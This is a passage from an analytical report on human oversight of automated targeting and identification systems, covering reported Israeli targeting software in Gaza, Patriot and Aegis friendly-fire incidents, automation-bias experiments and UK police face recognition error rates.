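Because people move, the army linked them to their family homes and used several programs to track when they were there. One program, called "Where's Daddy?", followed people on the target lists and alerted an officer when one entered the house. The officer could then mark the house for bombing. The officers said that the army preferred to attack people at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

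Hours could pass between an alert and the bombing. In one case that an officer described to +972 Magazine, the target was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building.

Another program estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. It took the number of people who lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who were estimated to have left. If that share was half, a house with ten residents counted as holding five people. The officers said nobody watched the houses to check.

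That method can be right on average but wrong about nearly every house. If ten people normally live in each house and half the families have left together, the average is five people per house, but half the houses hold ten and the rest are empty. The tracking program also picks out houses where someone is at home, so the army mostly bombs full ones. An officer with permission to kill five civilians could therefore approve a strike on a house that held twice as many.

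The army set these allowances in advance. One officer said that in the first weeks it permitted up to 20 civilian deaths for each suspected junior militant, and another said up to 15. B. recalled that the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and then rose again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. These numbers are limits for single strikes, so multiplying them by the number of targets would not estimate the death toll. Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run the air war against Islamic State, said that the American allowance for a low-level commander was typically zero. Under that limit, the same list of names would have led to far fewer strikes on homes, so the number of strikes depended heavily on the army's rules and not just its software.

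The officers said the army stopped checking who had been killed in strikes on junior targets. It therefore lost evidence that could have shown how often Lavender was wrong.

### What the figures measure

Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as potential targets. This best-known figure was a peak, and B. explained that the total changed constantly with the cut-off. The figure does not show how many people the army attacked.

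About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged that Lavender had marked about 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the sample's 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list at its peak, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them.

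That calculation holds only if the sample was representative, the checkers judged correctly, and the cut-off stayed the same. With a hypothetical sample of 300, chance alone would give a 95% range of about 2,400 to 5,000 people. The cut-off matters more. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to flag civil defence workers and police officers, so the longest list may well have had the highest error rate.

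It is also unclear what the checkers counted as an error. The magazine says in one place that they tested whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, and in another that the 10% judged to be errors were not in its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so if the checkers counted civilian employees such as police officers as correct matches, the list could have included well over 3,700 civilians.

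In a population of 2.3 million, 3,700 people is about 0.16%, so a developer could truthfully report a false alarm rate below 0.2% for a system that put thousands of civilians on a list of people to kill.

The 20-second figure comes from B. alone. He spent that time confirming that a target was male, since the army assumed that the armed groups' military wings had no women. At that rate, checking every name on the peak list would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours, which one person could complete in about 17 shifts of 12 hours. This estimate assumes that other officers took as long as B. did, and it excludes the separate examination of expected civilian deaths before a strike.

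The check could reveal that a woman was using a militant's phone, but not that another man was. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose because the target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

Such short checks were a choice about priorities, and lack of time does not fully explain them. B. did dozens a day, which at 20 seconds each is probably less than half an hour's work. Spending ten minutes on every name would have taken about 6,200 hours, or just over six days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. Ten minutes might not have been enough to prove that someone belonged to an armed group, but it would often have been enough to ask who was holding the phone. Another officer defended the practice by saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

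The officers' accounts partly conflict on dates. One said the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two of the war. But the army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists after about two weeks, and another officer said tens of thousands of names entered the tracking systems some weeks later, when ground troops went in. It is therefore uncertain how long the army used the lists at full scale and how many of the people on them it bombed.

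### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a written reply to the Guardian, which published the officers' accounts alongside +972 Magazine. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said its information systems only help analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's stricter directives.

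On civilian deaths, the military replied that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected harm for each target. It said that commanders judge proportionality from what they know before a strike, and do not carry it out if the expected harm is excessive. It also said that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its legal policy had not changed during the war. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and said that it investigates exceptional incidents. It defended unguided bombs as standard weapons that its aircraft release precisely, and said that a clear majority of its munitions were guided. It rejected outright the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

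| Subject | The officers' account | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people as likely militants | Cross-references intelligence and predicts nothing |
| Checks on junior targets | Whether the target is male | Independent verification of every target |
| Expected civilian deaths | Limits set in advance | A separate assessment for each target |
| Bombs | Unguided ones for junior targets | Mostly guided ones overall |
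| Final approval | A person | A person |

The accounts conflict on the first three subjects. Both accounts of the bombs can be true, because the officers were describing one class of target and the military was describing its whole campaign. The officers and the military agree that a person approves each strike. The officers also supported part of the complaint about Hamas, saying that its tunnels ran under hospitals and schools. But they added that the army routinely chose to bomb suspected militants in homes where there was no military activity.

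The officers' claim about scoring has the best support. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He didn't name Lavender, but even if he meant another tool, it was the kind of system the military denies using.

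The evidence on checking is weaker because it comes from the officers' own accounts. But much of the military's reply describes what its directives require, and officers under pressure can ignore directives. According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families. This fits the account of strikes on homes, although it does not show which program, if any, selected the homes.

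The officers were describing their own part in killing civilians, which makes it less likely that they invented their accounts. But they also had a reason to exaggerate the machine's role, because blaming it may have helped them live with what they had done. B. said that the machine "did it coldly", which made the work easier. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the military's systems, but that the evidence suggests the military was more concerned with speed than accuracy.

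### Stored phone calls and Microsoft

A system that scores a whole population needs data on everyone in it. Unit 8200 once stored the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it regarded as suspects. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that the unit had since moved recordings of millions of calls onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The project followed a meeting in late 2021 between Sariel and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

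This investigation had firmer evidence than the one on Lavender. It drew on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, as well as leaked company documents. The documents suggested that the Israeli military kept 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

Recordings become useful for targeting once software turns them into searchable text. The Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could cross-check against its own AI targeting systems, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. A mistranslation can end up in a person's profile. Unit 8200 also had a system that rated Palestinians' text messages by how dangerous they seemed.

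Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the stored calls to plan air strikes in Gaza. Nobody has publicly traced a particular recording to a particular Lavender score, so the link between the archive and that program is plausible but unproven. Several sources said that the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it searched the archive for one. Keeping everyone's calls makes this possible because almost anyone will have said something suspicious at some point.

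In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September, the company's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified services for a unit of the ministry (Smith, 2025).

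After the August report, the Israeli military had said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings, unless the military meant only that Microsoft's staff did not handle the data themselves. It is also a reason to be cautious about the military's equally categorical denials about Lavender.

Microsoft's investigators looked only at the company's own business records. Microsoft and its lawyers did not open the ministry's files, citing customer privacy, so the review could not establish whose calls the files contained or whether anyone had used them to choose a target. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the factual findings unchanged when the inquiry ended in June 2026. The company promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it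 oversees employees with foreign security clearances, and a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously.

The head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, had left by then, following an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work for the ministry, according to Israeli press reports cited by The Decoder. The surveillance may have continued elsewhere. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that a civil liberties group has asked the data protection regulator in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters, to act, alleging that processing the data facilitated war crimes.

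### Legal findings and newer accounts

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It concluded that forces broke the laws of war if they harmed civilians by acting on the tools' output without enough scrutiny. In June 2025, a UN special rapporteur stated as fact that the military had developed Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" to process data and generate lists of targets. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) treats this statement as confirmation. The statement contradicts the military's description of Lavender, but it doesn't establish how carefully analysts checked the names.

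A later legal analysis, which the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss with Kurz (2026) in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, concludes that Lavender itself violates international humanitarian law. This claim is stronger than Human Rights Watch's because it faults the system as well as careless use of it. The training data and the moving cut-off give it some support. The military describes Lavender roughly as a scoring program that only suggests whom to investigate, which would be much easier to defend.

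*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and authoritarian practices, attributes the danger of Lavender to links between military databases, a loose definition of a target, and a 10% error rate. The list is sensible, but the error rate comes from earlier reporting on Lavender, so the study provides no second measurement of it.

Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (November 2026) focuses on the political leadership. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) summarises a cabinet exchange from this account. Forty-eight hours into the bombing, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that 1,500 targets had been struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu told him to flatten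 buildings with whatever he had. The AI systems reportedly came into use after that, and by the 35th day the army had announced 15,000 targets struck.

The Israeli army struck about 750 targets a day in the first two days of the bombing and about 410 a day over the next 33, so these figures do not show that AI made the bombing faster. The software may instead have kept the army from running out of targets. At 100 targets a day, Gospel could have supplied only 3,300 of the 13,500 targets struck in those 33 days, or about a quarter.

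Ben Daniel argues that AI also made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The officers' testimony supports this for junior targets. Each name came with a score, an estimate of civilian deaths and a person's approval, but the officers said no one who approved it had to check whether the man was a militant.

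## Whether human supervisors catch the software's errors: Patriot in 2003 and later experiments

Officials usually answer worries about targeting software by saying that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Cooper said this about the campaign against Iran, and the Israeli military says it about Gaza. Diplomats have struggled to agree on what that person must do. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under either wording, human supervision protects people only if the supervisor notices when the software is wrong and has time to act.

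Some of the best evidence on whether supervisors catch the software's errors comes from Patriot, an American air defence system whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

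Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the US briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army instructed crews not to use automatic mode when it fielded the system in 1984. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because nobody could complete the steps to engage a ballistic missile fast enough by hand. Automatic fire has been accepted in air defence ever since.

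### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found no single cause. Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

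A working transponder would still have saved the Tornado. In identification friend or foe (IFF), air defences send a coded radio signal and friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. The battery crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft.

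The inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide. It concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says they had less than ten seconds. The figures may cover different intervals, but neither account explains the difference. It matters because ten seconds would hardly be enough time to call the neighbouring battery, which a crew could do in a minute.

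The sources also leave some doubt about what the crew had to do. The British summary says they launched the missile, whereas Hawley treats the shootdown as a result of automatic operation, in which the missile would launch unless they stopped it. In either case they followed their orders. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

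### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Crews left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a radar track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. While searching for the ballistic missile, the interceptor's own seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

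The precaution added a human decision, but its effect depended on a setting that the director either did not know about or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered the board's reasoning hindsight and doubted the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft, but they did not fire at anything else either. Hawley points out that no more ballistic missiles came, which was lucky because crews often don't have enough time to ask permission.

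### Why crews believed the screen

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the number of targets with the number of friendly aircraft. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but 18% of its 11 engagements. The share was high because real targets were scarce, as with the missile launchers in the earlier example.

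A crew that had watched the software handle friendly aircraft correctly for days therefore had good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust a particular missile warning. Their training did not teach them this difference. The British inquiry found that instructors taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and paid little attention to false alarms. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened.

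The Army also had warnings about the software. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. After 1991 the Army had cut training and put less experienced people in the control vans. The Army had taught its crews automation bias, which is normally an individual's mistake.

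The job would have been hard even with better training. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's review, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a screen when almost nothing goes wrong. When something does, they need time to work out what is happening before they can judge whether the software is right. US policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but Hawley says that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

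### The case for automatic fire

Patriot did well at its main job, intercepting ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the ballistic missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Despite his criticism, Hawley says that a mass missile attack clearly requires a high level of automation. Operators who trust the software too little and insist on checking each target could be overwhelmed, and people on the ground would die as a result.

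People also misidentify targets without prompting from software. In a third incident in Iraq, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

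Cheap attack drones have strengthened the argument for automatic guns and interceptors. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers two kilometres in 40 seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator who must approve each shot has four seconds per drone. A short-range gun beside a power station is a fairly good candidate for automatic fire, because commanders can keep friendly aircraft out of its reach. Keeping them clear of an interceptor that flies tens of kilometres is harder, and the risk to them starts to resemble the risk from Patriot in 2003. Both weapons are easier to justify than automatic strikes on the ground, because using them doesn't require identifying who is inside a building.

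### A cruiser in the Red Sea

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces. The crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which summarises the Navy's investigation.

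The Gettysburg case repeats much of the Tornado case. The cruiser's IFF system kept failing, and the crew on watch did not know it was down. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been losing its connection for days. But this time the investigators treated the launch as the commanding officer's own decision and judged it wrong given all the information available. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan the group's 21 December attack on the Houthis.

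Many people could have intervened. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes, meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that word of a possible friendly fire incident then spread for minutes while nobody gave an order.

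The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and found that the IFF problem affected other ships too. Friendly fire has continued in the region. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and another US aircraft brought down an F-16 on 4 December (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). It is too early to say whether software contributed to either event.

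### What experiments have measured

Accidents give a biased picture because the errors that operators catch don't lead to inquiries. Experiments can count both caught and missed errors. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice that was right or wrong at random. They were told that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst.

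People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with middling knowledge and experience and 16% among those with the most. Willingness to defer to AI seems to rise with a little familiarity, then fall as familiarity grows. Some of the advice was correct, however, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

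| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to make an error by following the AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap. The difference is encouraging, but the cadets still made such errors about one time in 12, even though the pictures were clear enough for them to check the answer themselves.

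Why the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training helped, but say they cannot prove it. The civilians scored little better than chance during practice, so they had less reason to stand by their own answers. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, age and sex, but not for the three years between the surveys. The cadets were also volunteers answering a 12-minute questionnaire, not a tired crew that believed a missile was coming. The test could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raises no alarm.

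The study also reports "algorithm aversion", or rejecting correct advice, in about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure is probably misleading because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, one would expect about 524 easy trials with advice, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet whose correct answer the AI confirmed had nothing to change but would count as having rejected good advice.

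Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which shows how little evidence exists. They also doubt the early reports that officers reviewed Lavender's targets in seconds. They attribute the outcome to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted, and so blame the rules more than anyone's bias.

### Which remedies work

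Investigators recommend training more often than any other remedy, and the cadets' results give it some support, but the Army's experience is less encouraging. After 2003 it added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. It also developed new software and a coordination centre that would let more people see the air picture, and tested them together in a 2006 exercise. Hawley reported that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required level of skill. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of what good training could achieve, but it does show how hard it is for an army to provide.

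Ten years later, Hawley wrote that training was still not much longer and that routine reassignments moved operators on before they became proficient. Similar errors continued to appear in tests, especially when events departed from the script. This is a particular problem for supervisors, whose main purpose is to handle unscripted situations.

Better software does not remove the need for training either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who never sees the system fail has no practice at recognising a failure. Commanders could provide that practice by adding false alarms to exercises, but crews would have to know that alarms in a real battle were not drills.

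A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made users check the answer for themselves worked better.

Showing uncertainty has had mixed results. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled well tested, but the label made almost no difference to the civilians. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the label is true, but in the experiment the label was uninformative because the researchers set it independently of whether the advice was correct. If an army called a system extensively tested without having tested it for the conditions in which it was being used, its best-trained operators would be more likely to follow the system's errors.

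People in a civilian experiment relied too much on an AI even when it offered them alternatives. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people were shown the AI's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They took its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. They did not show the same overreliance when they worked on smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer.

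A forced delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its changing flight path would have given the software new evidence. A delay may help less when it brings no new evidence. In the civilian experiment behind *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose deliberated for longer but tended to defer more often to an AI that was wrong. This trend was not a firm result, but it is plausible, because a person who looks at the same wrong label for another minute learns nothing new. A delay is most useful when somebody uses it to get another picture or call another unit. Against a ballistic missile, even a useful delay may lead to deaths.

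A second reviewer has the same limitation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reviewer misses 10% of false alarms. Two reviewers who judge independently would both miss only 1%, but if the second sees the first one's approval and the same faulty data, the rate may stay close to 10%. Extra people did not save the aircraft over the Red Sea when the cruiser's crew relied on the same wrong information, and further approvals in Minab could have added little if everyone relied on the same old record. The second reviewer should therefore use different evidence and decide before seeing the software's or the first reviewer's conclusion. Staff planning a strike on a fixed building usually have time for that.

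An air defence crew with ten seconds to act does not have time to check the software's judgement, so much of the protection against errors has to come from decisions made earlier. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over Patriot, but also repairs to the IFF system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor reduces the number of friendly aircraft that come near a battery's line of fire, which helps even if the operator trusts everything on the screen.

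## Face recognition, police drones and border towers

In police and border work, a decision loop usually ends in a stop, a dispatch, a search or an arrest. Errors are less often fatal than in war, but the systems scan far more people, nearly all of whom the police have no reason to suspect. A person the software wrongly flags in London or Detroit can show identity papers, find a lawyer and sue, so the public record of errors is more complete than it is for most weapons.

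### From a camera image to a stop

Live face recognition starts with a watchlist. Before London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) set up their cameras, staff load it with photographs of people the police want to arrest and some people under court restrictions. Cameras on a van or a lamppost then film everyone who walks past. A detector finds each face, and a neural network turns it into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers. The network's developers trained it to give similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

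A common method of comparing two faces treats their templates, which are lists of numbers, as vectors **a** and **b** and calculates their similarity as *s* = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|). The result is 1 for identical templates and lower for less similar ones. Makers scale their scores differently, so a score of 0.64 on one product does not mean the same as 0.64 on another.

The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist and raises an alert if a similarity score exceeds the threshold. The Metropolitan Police usually sets the threshold at 0.64 and never below 0.6, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. An alert shows an officer the camera image beside the watchlist photograph. The officer compares them, decides whether to approach, and asks who the person is. Officers decide whether to stop or arrest the people the software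 picks out.

Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) gives figures for single days. On 29 December 2025, cameras in the city centre scanned 34,400 faces in a little over four hours, compared them with a watchlist of 8,684 people and raised 11 alerts. Officers confirmed ten as correct, arrested three people and dealt with seven in other ways. The register lists the last alert as "true" but unconfirmed, so a force's false-alert rate depends partly on how it counts people its officers could not identify.

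A longer watchlist causes more false alarms, because each passer-by has more chances to resemble someone on it. If *q* is the chance that one comparison gives a false match and *N* is the length of the list, the chance of a false alert for one passer-by is roughly *Nq* when *Nq* is small. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's system, made by the Japanese company NEC. At a threshold of 0.6, it measured about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000, and one per 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Both results imply about one false match in 60 million comparisons. The system recognised 89% of the people who were on the list.

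| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 10 |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | No figure |
| British Transport Police trial, London, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Greater Manchester Police, 29 December 2025 | 34,400 | 3 | 0 |

In the 2025 calendar year, the Met counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces, and says that none led to an arrest. The NPL's rate for a 10,000-person list at a threshold of 0.6 would have produced about 500 false alerts. The Met's higher usual threshold probably explains much of the difference. The share of alerts that were false, which is what matters to an officer deciding whether to believe one, fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South East Londoner.

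Small police forces sometimes claim more accuracy than their data can support. Sussex Police called its facial recognition "100 percent" accurate after it produced 61 alerts in three months, none of them false, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. A system that got 3% of its alerts wrong would still have about a one-in-six chance of producing no false alerts in 61. Counting false alerts also doesn't show whether a system leads to arrests. Carter (2026), *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, describes a trial that made only one mistake but scanned half a million faces without leading to an arrest.

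### Results by sex and ethnicity

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the NPL's tests. According to a summary by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, false alerts did not differ significantly by race, age or sex at thresholds of 0.6 and above, but did at lower thresholds. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Mansfield told MPs the system "starts showing a bias against Black males and females combined" at those lower thresholds, but believed that the police did not use them.

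At a high threshold, the test produced too few false alerts to reveal anything but a very large difference between groups. Its "not significant" result therefore does not show that the groups fared equally. The results from street use are less reassuring. Eight of the ten people whom the Met's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Black people made up about 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census. They were probably a larger share of the people passing the cameras, since the Met often deploys them in areas such as Croydon. Even if that share was 40%, chance alone would put eight or more Black people among ten false alerts only about 1% of the time.

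The makeup of the watchlist may also explain part of the disparity. False matches tend to occur between people of the same sex and ethnicity, so if a watchlist contains many young Black men, a young Black man walking past has more chances of being falsely matched than other people do. Even an algorithm that was equally accurate for every group would then produce unequal results. Raising the match threshold would reduce the number of people affected but would not remove the imbalance.

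A face recognition system can also treat groups unequally even when its matches are correct. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says that Essex Police had paused live deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias risks. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) says that two studies did not find that any group was falsely identified more often than others, but did find that the algorithm recognised people on the watchlist more often in some groups than in others. Wanted people from a group that it recognises better are more likely to be caught. The police would then be enforcing the law unevenly, even though wanted people have no right to escape arrest.

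### Searches after a crime, and the arrest of Robert Williams

The best-documented wrongful arrests have come from retrospective searches, in which investigators compare a picture from a crime scene with a large database. British police search more than 19 million custody photographs this way. Even at the low error rate that the NPL measured for the Met's live system, a search of 19 million pictures would produce at least one false match about 27% of the time. The national database uses a different algorithm, and blurred stills from security cameras make the task harder.

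The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested that algorithm. At one of the lower thresholds, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Police leaders had earlier ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the order after forces complained about losing leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of those lost matches would have been real suspects, and the forces accepted more false leads, spread very unequally, to keep them.

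Officials argued that people would catch the errors. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says policing is confident that its training and procedures protect the public from the bias. The police inspectorate then examined those procedures. Its November 2026 report, summarised from the Guardian in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

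The case of Robert Williams, a Black man from near Detroit, shows how this happens. In October 2018 a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in the city. State police ran a poor still from the shop's camera through face recognition software, which ranked an old driving-licence photograph of Williams ninth among its candidates. A Detroit detective put that photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

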